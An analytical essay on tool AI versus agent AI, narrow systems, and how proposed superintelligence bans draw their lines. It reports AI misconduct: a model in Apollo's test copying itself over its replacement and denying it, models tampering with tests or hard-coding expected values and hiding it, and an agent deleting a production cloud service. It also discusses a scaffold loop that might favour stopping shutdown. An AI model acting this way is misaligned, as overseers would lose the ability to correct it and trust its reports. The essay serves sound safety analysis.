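Existing models sometimes behave as if they had goals. In his talk, Bengio describes a test by Apollo, an AI safety group, in which a model found a message that a new version would replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version, ran the command, and then claimed not to know what had happened. But developers had refined such models with reinforcement learning after training them to predict text, so we can't tell from the test which stage produced the behaviour.

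Lu and Bengio suspect that imitation explains some misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI. People often take risks for their companions, and a model could have learned this from human writing. But rewards for cooperation might also produce this behaviour. Not everyone behind Scientist AI considers imitation a grave danger. Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, argued with Marcus Hutter a year earlier that imitation learning is probably existentially safe, meaning that it is unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

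Asking a model that has only learned to predict text whether it would resist shutdown is a poor test of whether it has preferences. Suppose it reads the opening of a story in which a robot learns that engineers plan to replace it, and continues with an escape. It may only have predicted correctly what novelists write. A better test would put the model in a setting like the game with the marker, where its forecasts influence the outcome and would be equally accurate in either direction. Bengio and colleagues already suggest building toy settings of this kind to provide training data. If a model that had learned only to predict kept steering the marker towards +5 rather than −5, it would have a preference that nobody gave it.

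## Narrow superhuman systems

Bengio and colleagues would keep a system's knowledge broad and remove its goals. Developers of narrow systems limit the knowledge instead, and often leave the goals in. Neither precaution implies the other. A general predictor has no goals but covers everything from tax law to virology, while a chess engine has the goal of winning but operates only on a board. A program that trades wheat futures knows only one market, yet it picks its trades for their effect on a bank balance, so it is an agent with a goal about the world.

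### How narrowness limits harm

A narrow system may lack the concepts it would need to cause trouble. For example, an antibiotic-design program trained only on data about molecules and bacteria has no representation of its operators, its off switch or the internet. Even if training gave it an unwanted goal, it could pursue that goal only by preferring one molecule to another. Instrumental convergence doesn't apply to a system that can't represent money, computers or overseers, however good it is at chemistry.

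Narrowness can also limit what a system's outputs affect. A protein-structure predictor returns the positions of atoms, and nothing further happens until a person uses them.

How much protection narrowness gives depends on the field. A program trained only to persuade voters is narrow, but its field is human psychology, which it would need to manage its overseers. A program that runs a national power grid may be competent only with electricity and could still black out the country. A restricted output format doesn't keep the consequences small either, since the genome of a coronavirus has about 30,000 letters and fits into 7,500 bytes.

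Drexler would restrict a system's task but leave its knowledge broad. In his example, a translation system improves if it knows psychology, history and chemistry, and he sees no danger in superhuman knowledge of all three because the system's job is always to turn one text into another and then stop. If developers optimise the system for efficiency as well as quality, they penalise any computation that doesn't improve the translation. This is a good reason to expect little scheming, but the system still knows chemistry. A thief who copied it could retrain it to answer questions about poisons much more easily than he could retrain a system that had never learned any chemistry.

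### Yampolskiy's case for narrow AI

Yampolskiy would also restrict what the systems know. In his September interview on The Great Simplification (2026), he proposes that companies stop training models on all available data and instead train a model to solve only one specific problem, such as protein folding. People would then use the tool to cure diseases. On Triggernometry (2026), he describes a superintelligent system for curing cancer, built for one disease at a time, with a human deciding when to deploy it. In the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), he says that narrow tools could cure ageing. The same article reports that he wanted developers to pause work on superintelligence until they could assure its safety, but by September 2026 he was asking for a permanent ban.

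His argument that permanent control would require software that never makes a mistake seems to apply to narrow tools as well, because all of them make mistakes. He can answer that people survive the mistakes of narrow tools. In *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he reports that the AI accidents he has collected were always in proportion to what the system could do. For example, a tic-tac-toe program loses a game it should have drawn, or a spell checker misspells a word.

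This makes his position consistent but less reassuring about the tools he most wants. If accidents get worse as capability increases, a program that outperforms every biologist could cause accidents as serious as anything in biology.

His argument about testing has the same weakness. He says a developer can test a flight-scheduling program by checking for predictable errors, such as a departure after the date the passenger needs to arrive. He doesn't think anyone could guarantee that the inventions of a system capable of novel science would be harmless. But a superintelligent system for curing cancer would have to do novel science, and nobody could list in advance everything that might be wrong with its drugs.

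Small trials would still be a reasonable safeguard for a pill, but a poor one for a modified virus that spreads from patient to patient. His recommendation is therefore most convincing for narrow systems whose products people can test on a small scale and withdraw.

In Digital Disruption's *How Superintelligent AI Could Destroy Us All*, he gives chess and protein folding as examples of narrow AI, but admits that the term gets fuzzy for a large neural network with many capabilities. He also says that a sufficiently advanced narrow system may drift towards general capabilities, or somebody may quickly repurpose it. He still considers narrow AI a much better path than training on everything and seeing what happens. To keep a system narrow, he relies on restricting its training data, arguing that a system trained only on chess games is very unlikely to be able to do synthetic biology.

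That is surely right about chess, but it is less clear where to draw the line around a disease. A system for curing lung cancer might benefit from data on smoking habits, how patients describe their symptoms and why they abandon treatment, and it would learn more about people from each. Its developers could end up with a fairly general system without having decided to build one.

### Obedient tools in the wrong hands

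Yampolskiy compares a tool to a hammer, which can build a house or kill someone, depending on its user. The comparison understates what a superhuman tool contributes, because a hammer supplies very little of the skill needed for either job, whereas a program that designs pathogens could supply expertise its user lacks. He recognises the danger himself, suggesting on Digital Disruption that someone might use an AI tool to create a new virus and kill many people, though maybe not everyone.

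Protein design offers a documented example of how this could begin. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences that encode known toxins or other dangerous proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that freely available design programs could produce altered versions that the existing software did not reliably detect. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers to improve it. Detection rose greatly, although some versions still got through.

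The study was done entirely on computers and none of the proteins were made, so it doesn't show how many would have worked. But the design programs had no goals about the world, had no information about people, and did exactly what their users asked, so every precaution against a scheming machine would have been irrelevant.

Programs that find software flaws raise the same problem, because they produce the same list for an engineer who wants to repair the flaws and a criminal who wants to exploit them. Even a purely defensive tool can help an attacker. When an interviewer on Triggernometry asked whether a narrow system could detect faked videos, Yampolskiy replied that forgers would use whatever revealed a fake to improve the next one.

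These are cases of misuse, in which someone who wants to do harm can direct the system and switch it off. The uncontrollability arguments are about loss of control, in which nobody can do either, so a system to which none of them apply can still be catastrophic. Making a tool more obedient may even make misuse worse, because the tool will then follow a murderer's instructions more reliably.

The remedies also differ. Restricting who can use a system and checking what people make with it, as the DNA companies do, helps more than removing the system's goals, which does nothing to stop its user. In April 2026 Yampolskiy mentioned that Anthropic was holding back a model that was unusually good at hacking and giving it first to people who defend computer networks. That was a general model, but developers could do the same with a narrow one.

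Drexler reaches a similar conclusion about his own proposal. He thinks the problem of what advanced AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable, which leaves the problem of how people will choose to use them.

### Whether the best performance requires generality

Few people would settle for narrow systems if they performed much worse than general ones. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, one of the most common arguments for racing to superintelligence is that it will cure cancer. Yampolskiy replies that narrow tools could provide most of the same benefits, which is partly a prediction about how well those tools would perform.

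Results in games support him. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and surpassed the best existing programs at each by playing against itself. It needed no other information, because a game provides unlimited practice and an exact score.

Predicting protein structure is a more impressive case because it matters outside the laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins mainly from a public archive of structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. It transformed its field even though it cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

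The evidence from mathematical proof is more mixed. A proof checker such as Lean provides an exact score, as a game does. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which specialises in Lean proofs, and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. But AlphaProof depended on a general language model to translate its practice problems into Lean. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems and wrote their solutions in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Astra, which solved ten long-open research problems in 2026, was also a general model.

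A plausible reason for the difference is that everything relevant to a chess move is on the board, while a mathematician working on an open problem has to decide which known results might help. Those results may be scattered across papers in several fields, all written in prose. Broad reading helps with that decision, but not with choosing a chess move.

Still, the comparison doesn't show that research mathematics requires generality. The leading general models had much larger markets to justify their expense, and their developers also trained them intensively on mathematics. Measuring what breadth contributes would require spending as much on a model trained only on mathematics. Even that model would probably need training on mathematical prose, and would learn a good deal of English from it.

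The evidence supports narrow systems in fields with good data, a clear measure of success and little dependence on other subjects. Curing a disease doesn't fit that description very well, because it requires reading the literature, choosing a target in the body, designing a molecule, predicting its side effects and planning a trial. AlphaFold helps with some of these steps. Developers could cover the rest without a general model by building a narrow system for each and connecting them.

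### Drexler's model of many services

In 2019, Drexler proposed something like this for the whole economy, which he called "comprehensive AI services". A service is a bounded job that a system performs on request, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft bracket. Some services coordinate others, and some build and test new systems when a customer needs something that no existing service provides. As the range of services grew, the collection would come closer to performing every task.

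He argues that rapid progress doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself, because AI can gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. His examples from 2017 include programs that searched for better network designs. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, an update published after language models had become widespread, the most striking example is that language models generate training data for other language models. The translator and the bracket designer don't need any machinery for developing AI, so developers can keep those products fixed and test them thoroughly before release.

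If Drexler is right, narrow components could together do everything a superintelligence can. The collection would then be a superintelligence by the capability definition, even though none of its components was. Coordination is the doubtful step, because a coordinator must know a little about every component to work out which ones might solve an unfamiliar problem. For an open problem in mathematics, it might need the same breadth as a general model. Drexler accepts broad knowledge in a component as long as its task is bounded. Yampolskiy wants every component to be ignorant of most subjects, which would make a good coordinator harder to build.

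The collection can also regain the properties that its parts lack.

| Property | How a collection of services can regain it | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals about the world | A coordinator, or the process that updates the services, selects for effects on the world | Train on fixed records, and let people choose between plans |
| Power to act | One service controls money, accounts or equipment | Require approval for each action |
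| Persistence across tasks | Services share a database | Erase or restrict what they share |
| Generality | There are enough services, or one that builds more | Limit which services people may build or connect |
| Self-modification | Development services replace other services | Test every replacement before connecting it |

Testing each service separately would not be enough. If there are 200 services and each job uses ten in a row, there are 200^10, or about 10^23, possible sequences. A harmless description of a protein from one service could become a dangerous order when a second service converts it into a DNA sequence and a third sends that to a manufacturer.

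Goals are the most important property in the table and the hardest to notice. Suppose a hospital uses one service to predict which patients will miss appointments and another to write reminders. Every month, a third service keeps whichever style of reminder led to the fewest missed appointments. If frightening messages work best, the reminders will become more frightening over time, because the monthly update selects them for their effect on patients. An engineer who examined the predictor and the writer separately would not find the goal of reducing missed appointments in either of them.

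Drexler argues that a collection of AI services need not behave like a single agent or maximise anything, even if each service pursues a goal. A city, for example, has no single plan, though its inhabitants all have goals. He also considers collusion between systems fragile and easy to disrupt. But he lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and says that AI services could help people develop dangerous agents and empower bad actors. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, similarly thinks that services may be safer and easier to control than a general agent, but remains concerned about malicious users.

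Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* asks how people could apply superintelligent-level capabilities to important tasks without losing control. It proposes "agency architectures", ways of organising the work so that the system as a whole stays steerable. For example, a drug company might have one system propose treatments, a second look for faults in them, and a committee of doctors choose between them. A separate system would then carry out only what the committee had approved.

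This arrangement has an advantage over a single general model because people can read what passes between the parts and disconnect one without losing the others. The hospital could require a nurse to approve each new style of reminder. But that protection lasts only while the nurse keeps reading them, and the hospital would save money by letting the update run automatically.

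## Whether a tool stays a tool once people use it

If the hospital stops asking a nurse to approve new reminders, each of its services stays the same, and an engineer who certified them individually last year could do so again. But together, the services now act on patients without anyone's approval.

Whether people can control a system may depend on whether "the system" means the model alone, the model and its scaffold, or the model, its scaffold and its users. A proof about the model does not necessarily hold for the larger system. An AI agent can pursue a goal, for example, even though none of its transistors does. Engineers build predictable machines from billions of parts, but they have to design and test the whole machine as well as the parts. Bengio and colleagues' bound does not cover agents that people build on their Predictor.

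Users can change what a system does even without a scaffold. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, gives the example of navigation programs. A program may send each driver along the fastest route for that driver, but if thousands follow its advice, traffic shifts and everyone's journey can take longer. The program has no goal for the city's traffic, and the drivers make every turn themselves.

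### A loop of four lines

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. Suppose a shop owner has a predictor that estimates probabilities and does nothing else, and she wants to sell 500 umbrellas by Friday. A programmer could write her this scaffold:

| Line of the scaffold | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the predictor which next step would make the goal most likely | A goal about the world |
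| 2. Execute that step | Power to act |
| 3. Report the result to the predictor, with all the earlier results | Persistence |
| 4. Go back to line 1 | None of the five properties, but nobody has to start the next round |

In line 1 the scaffold picks the step *a* with the highest

P(G | *h*, *a*),

where G is the goal and *h* is the record of what has happened so far. Suppose the predictor gives a 12 per cent chance of success if the shop emails its old customers, 20 per cent if it cuts the price and 31 per cent if it posts invented reviews. The scaffold posts the reviews. The predictor has answered three questions honestly, and it would have given a police officer the same answers.

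The predictor was already general. The record lets the agent carry a plan from one step to the next, but the agent has persistence across tasks only if the programmer keeps the record after Friday. The agent still can't modify itself unless the available steps include editing the scaffold or retraining the predictor.

Arguments that superintelligence is uncontrollable can apply to the loop even if they don't apply to the predictor. If the owner switches the program off, the shop will probably sell fewer umbrellas, so a step that stops her from switching it off may get a higher score than one that doesn't. A more accurate predictor would identify such steps more reliably. A proof that the predictor is accurate is therefore no evidence that the loop is safe.

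However, the agent's goal is in a line of code that anyone can read and change. The programmer could have a person approve each step before line 2, ask the predictor about possible harm, or stop the loop after ten rounds. These precautions are much more promising here than against an agent with a hidden goal, because the predictor has no goal that would lead it to help the loop evade them. But anyone who gets a copy of the predictor can write a loop without these precautions.

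### When the best plan is to build an agent

A tool may even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more useful than all the others. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan becomes better the smarter the tool is.

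Suppose a city's planning program calculates that rebuilding the most dangerous junctions would prevent 20 deaths a year, while giving the program control of every traffic light would prevent 45. The program prints the second plan because it scores higher. Armstrong adds that a plan might turn the tool into an agent less openly, through a complicated series of steps, or might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

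A commenter objected that a tool is passive, so a tool told to do something finite and then stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent.

That reply is correct, but as Paul Christiano has pointed out, a system may be good at finding the action that would maximise X without wanting X. If the city asked the same program how to minimise spending on roads, the program would rank plans by their cost and might recommend removing the traffic lights. It therefore has no reason to hide the conversion or argue for it. Armstrong says that a tool might mislead people about its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it, but a tool with such preferences would already be an agent.

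He still identifies a real danger with planning software, though not with a weather model, which never recommends anything. The council could exclude every plan that gives software direct control of equipment, but a rule against plans under which officials gradually come to do whatever the program recommends would be much harder to write. And if the program's figures are right, the council will be tempted to give it control of the traffic lights even without being deceived.

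### The economic case for agents

Gwern argues that tools lose to agents for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence. The economic reason is that people mostly want results, and an agent delivers them without a person having to do part of the work. For example, a passenger would rather arrive than get excellent directions.

Companies also have a stronger reason to remove the human step as the software gets faster. Suppose a program takes nine hours to draft a contract and a lawyer takes one hour to review it. Removing the lawyer would save only a tenth of the time. If a better program drafts the contract in five minutes, the same review takes up 60 of the 65 minutes, and the company could produce contracts 13 times as fast without it.

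At some point, human involvement may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly chose between moves that the computer suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, sometimes just a click on the wrong square.

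Chess is unusually well suited to removing the human, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a lost game does little harm. Where mistakes do serious harm, a slow reviewer can be worth the delay. Gwern's own example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned, shows the danger of speed, since the firm kept losing money while people were still looking for the problem. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can delay the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

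This claim convincingly describes what companies will want, but it gives no reason to think that a tool changes by itself. If a company keeps its lawyer, the system it uses is still a tool.

### Whether agency makes a system more intelligent

Gwern claims that agents learn and reason better because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from. If so, a developer who removed a system's agency would also lose some of its intelligence, which would be a bigger problem for anyone who wants superhuman tools.

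Part of the argument is a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. Gwern notes that this is true if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But the two could still be equally good, and the proof doesn't show how large any difference would be.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a drug starts to damage cells, to within a thousandth of the range it is considering. If it tests evenly spaced doses, it needs about a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because each test halves that range and 2^10 = 1,024. Gwern cites mathematical results of this kind and the Go program AlphaGo, which learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

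"Agency" has a very broad meaning in this argument. Gwern counts a network as taking actions when it chooses which parts of a text to focus on, or how long to work on a hard question. A system can make many such choices without having any of the five properties. For example, a procedure that always tests the middle dose chooses its data but has no goal about the patients who will take the drug.

For several years after Gwern published the essay in 2016, the evidence mostly favoured training systems to predict rather than to act. Developers trained ever larger networks to predict text from fixed collections, and the networks learned to translate, summarise and write programs. The networks didn't select their own data or run experiments, although they did select which parts of a text to focus on.

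Reinforcement learning has also produced large gains since late 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent by rewarding correct answers. Such a model learns to try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, so it chooses what to compute, much as Gwern predicted.

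But these rewards depended only on whether an answer was correct, which a program can check without the model affecting anything outside the computer. The gains are therefore good evidence that choosing what to compute makes a system more capable, but much weaker evidence that the system also needs goals about the world. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks on computers, and rewarding the results of those tasks could more easily produce such goals.

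The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents are likely to specialise rather than compete. He thinks it is hard to find a better way of turning computation into intelligence than training a model to predict fixed data. A large predictor can then supply most of the intelligence, while a small addition adapts it to a particular purpose. For example, he estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation used to build GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, went into the predictor.

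Developers have since spent far more on reinforcement learning, so that percentage is out of date. Barak's main point is still plausible, since reinforcement learning works much better on a model that already knows a great deal. But it also implies that anyone who has a predictor can turn it into an agent with little more work, because the predictor would already contain nearly all the intelligence. Barak expects people to build agents and doesn't argue that a human must always approve their actions.

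### Whether training for effectiveness creates drive

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, doubt that developers can keep a highly effective system passive. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that Claude also hid this.

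Soares had given a fuller argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). A long project, such as designing a new kind of aircraft, runs into unforeseen obstacles. To succeed, a system has to find a way round each one and return to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about feelings. He argues that such a system could pursue a target its developers didn't intend, and would then treat their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

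Christiano objected that this confuses two meanings of "want". A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways around obstacles, and will do the same for Y if asked about Y next. People can therefore control what it "wants" in this sense by changing the question. The danger comes from a system that keeps its own goal whatever people ask for, and skill at suggesting solutions doesn't show that a system has such a goal.

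Soares answers that nobody can get a complete plan for a hard project in advance. If each of 20 experiments could have ten different results, a plan covering every case would have 10^20 branches, so the owner would have to report each result to the system and ask what to do next. But that makes the owner part of the loop. The loop as a whole keeps returning to its target, while the predictor inside it may only be answering a series of separate questions.

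Which of them is right about a particular system probably depends on how its developers trained it. If they reward a system only when a six-month project succeeds, they favour whatever behaviour gets it past obstacles, including obstacles that people put in its way. If they have a person rate each hour's work by how sensible it looks, the system has less reason to pursue the final result, though it may learn to impress the rater. Training on fixed records also rewards effectiveness, but the task has no obstacles in the world to overcome. A critical review posted under Soares's essay adds that people can avoid building systems that pursue long projects by themselves, for example by keeping a human in the loop.

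Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence from systems that developers had trained to succeed at tasks, often with the ability to run programs. This evidence supports their view of how companies currently make AI. They also say the leading companies are trying to build agents because customers and investors want them.

Reports in 2026 described two incidents involving AI agents. In one, a coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of over 13 hours, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). In the other, about 700 agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Developers had chosen to build these systems to act by themselves, so the incidents are not evidence that tools must become agents.

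### Approving advice that nobody can assess

People can lose control even when neither the model nor its scaffold is an agent. Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so by their definition people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose a finance ministry can switch off its forecasting program at any time but can no longer plan a budget without it. The ministry has lost much of its ability to pursue its own goals. This wouldn't count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which requires the AI to operate outside anyone's control.

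One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag welfare applicants as high-risk. The system discriminated against some groups, and authorities falsely accused thousands of families of fraud. The system could cause this harm without resisting anyone or pursuing a goal of its own because officials acted on its results.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people follow bad advice from an AI, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the study, 1,372 people took part in three preregistered experiments. They could consult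 an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether its advice was right.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people without the assistant answered about 46 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Accuracy rose to 71 per cent when the assistant gave correct advice and fell to about 31 per cent when it gave faulty advice. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90 per cent of the time and wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

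Shaw and Nave found that time pressure and incentives affected how well people did overall, but that faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI more. People often didn't check the advice when they could have. Anyone can check the price of a ball in a few seconds, so the study doesn't show that people were unable to assess the advice.

Relying on the assistant could still be sensible on average. If it is right with probability r, these figures imply an average accuracy of

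71r + 31(1 − r) per cent,

which exceeds 46 per cent whenever r is above 0.375. An assistant that was wrong more often than right could therefore still improve people's results. People who use a much better one have good reason to trust it, and little reason to suppose that today's answer is the bad one.

Approval then adds very little protection. Suppose a superhuman adviser gives harmful advice once in 1,000 cases and its readers follow 80 per cent of the harmful advice. They will act on harmful advice once in 1,250 cases, compared with once in 1,000 if they followed all of it. A medical regulator with expert staff and time to run its own tests should do much better than volunteers solving puzzles. But its staff may find a superhuman adviser's mistakes far harder to recognise than a wrong answer about the price of a ball.

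Long use can also weaken people's ability to check a tool's advice. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which people worked with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. In the fractions task, people who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent among people who had never had it. Chin and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors who regularly used AI during endoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths. Human approvers need the skill of assessing advice to be useful, so losing it does more harm than losing a skill people no longer need, such as lighting a fire by rubbing sticks together.

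If officials adopt whatever a planning program ranks highest, they have taken over line 2 of the loop. They execute each step, report the result and ask for the next one. The program may have no goal about whether they follow its advice, yet the office and the program together pursue the objective somebody typed in, including any mistake in it. The officials can still refuse, but this is an advantage over software that acts by itself only if they know when to do so.

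An office could test its approvers by occasionally inserting bad advice and counting how much of it they reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays. The office could also require officials to write down their own answer before they see the program's advice, and to make some decisions without it. These methods would show whether people had stopped paying attention. They would be less useful for mistakes that no human can recognise, because nobody would know how to write the test cases.

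## Whether a tool-only path fits a ban that awaits scientific consensus

If people can struggle to supervise a superhuman adviser that never acts on its own, anyone who proposes building only tools for now has to specify which tools they mean. The best-known such proposal combines support for tools with a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

### What the Statement covers

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, want nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists widely agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

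The sentence they signed doesn't define superintelligence. A short preamble describes it as something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and that many leading AI companies want to build "alongside tools". This description covers only what a system can do, not its goals, autonomy or power to act.

A protein-design system could outperform every biologist at designing proteins and be unable to do anything else. A general oracle would answer any question better than any human but have no goals about the world. A general agent would know as much as the oracle and also pursue goals by itself.

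The protein designer falls outside the description, however good it gets, and the agent falls inside it. The oracle appears to fall inside too, because answering questions could be enough to outperform people at a task such as negotiating a contract. The mental part of negotiating is working out what to say next, and the oracle could answer that question at every turn. The description is about what a system can do, so it doesn't matter whether the owner lets the oracle negotiate.

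The words "alongside tools" suggest that the drafters saw tools and superintelligence as separate, and they may never have considered a system that was both. Hardin's press release doesn't settle how to classify such a system. It lowers the threshold from essentially all cognitive tasks to "most", so a system that beat everyone at 700 out of 1,000 such tasks would be superintelligent under the press release but not under the Statement. It also calls for controllable tools that "solve specific problems" in fields such as health and energy. The protein designer fits that description well, but an oracle that covers every subject doesn't.

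### Other places to draw the line

Aguirre would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His rule allows the protein designer, which lacks generality, and forbids the agent. It also allows the oracle if its autonomy stays low and people's control over it matches its capability. Aguirre is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Statement, but his rule might permit a system that the Statement appears to ban.

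In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary contains no exemption for systems without goals, and the phrase "can easily be modified" would make one hard to justify, since a short scaffold can turn an oracle into an agent.

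Sanders and Casar described the AI more narrowly when they introduced the bill three weeks later. According to the release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the description covers only AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains". The change matters because general models already on the market arguably match people across a broad range of tasks. Both descriptions cover the oracle.

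The same bill could also ban the protein-design program. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Casar hopes that AI will lead to medical breakthroughs, but a program that can design a protein to block a toxin may well be able to design a better toxin. Read strictly, the precursor rule would therefore forbid some of the tools that supporters of a ban most want.

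A British bill introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel uses a different test. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it covers systems that could seriously damage national security through their capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would not be a tool but an entity that could replicate itself and resist shutdown. He was describing an agent, but the bill's test is again about capability. It is unclear whether an oracle that can only explain to somebody else how to defeat the authorities has that capability.

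ControlAI, the campaign group that drew up the bill, supports specialised AI for science and medicine. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes superintelligence in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security". That wording excludes oracles more clearly than the bill does.

An earlier US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a testing programme instead of a ban. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. A general oracle appears to fall outside that definition until somebody runs it in a loop.

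The most detailed plan for an international ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. People could keep using existing models. Inspectors can measure computation without understanding the model, but the amount of computation has little to do with whether a system is a tool. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale reported training its largest protein model with slightly more than 10^24 operations, so a successor trained with as much computation would be illegal unless negotiators added an exception. A scaffold that turns an existing model into an agent needs no training, so the limit would not stop it, and the agreement would have to rely on its restrictions on research and its monitoring of chips.

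| Boundary | Protein designer | General oracle | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future of Life Institute's Statement | Allowed | Apparently banned | Banned |
| Aguirre's rule | Allowed | Allowed if autonomy is low and control is adequate | Banned |
| Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence | Allowed, unless it could disempower humanity | Banned | Banned |
| Their rule on precursors | Banned if it can help design weapons | Probably banned | Probably banned |
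| Sobel's bill | Probably allowed | Unclear | Banned |
| S. 2938 (testing only) | Not superintelligence | Apparently not superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues' training limit | Depends on computation | Depends on computation | Depends on computation; a scaffold adds none |

Legislators have good reason to base a ban on capability rather than goals. An inspector can give a system a thousand tasks and count how many it does better than people, but nobody has a comparable test for the absence of goals. If the law exempted systems without goals, a company could also pass an inspection with an oracle and then run it in a loop as an agent. However, a ban based on capability gives developers no legal benefit for removing a system's goals, although a system without goals would be much less likely to resist its operators.

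### If the ban never applies to tools

A tool-only path could fit the Statement because the ban does not cover tools. Companies would build narrow systems without waiting for consensus, and the ban's conditions would apply only to superintelligence. This matches what several signatories said when they signed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and favoured controllable tools that help people today.

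Narrow tools might help scientists reach a consensus. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a research programme by Tegmark and Omohundro that would extract readable algorithms from trained networks and then prove that the algorithms meet safety requirements. The programme would need an enormous number of proofs. A superhuman theorem prover could write many of them, and a simple program could check them.

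The difficulty is deciding what counts as a tool. If the exemption covers a general oracle, companies can legally build what the Statement describes as a superintelligence, and anyone who obtains it can use it to build an agent. If the exemption covers only narrow systems, somebody has to decide how many fields a system may know and how many narrow systems a company may connect before the collection counts as a superintelligence.

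Work on tools could also make a banned system easier to develop. Scher and colleagues want to restrict some research on algorithms because better methods make models more capable at the same scale of training. A more efficient way to train protein-design models, for example, might also work for general models. Scher and colleagues also point out that most of the large-scale risks from advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, mass surveillance and wars, come from increasingly capable tools. They think humanity could probably survive these, which is a reason to ban superintelligence first but not to leave tools unregulated.

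The exemption works best for narrow systems subject to ordinary safety rules. It works badly for the general oracle, which is the most useful tool but also the easiest to turn into something other than a tool.

### If an oracle comes first

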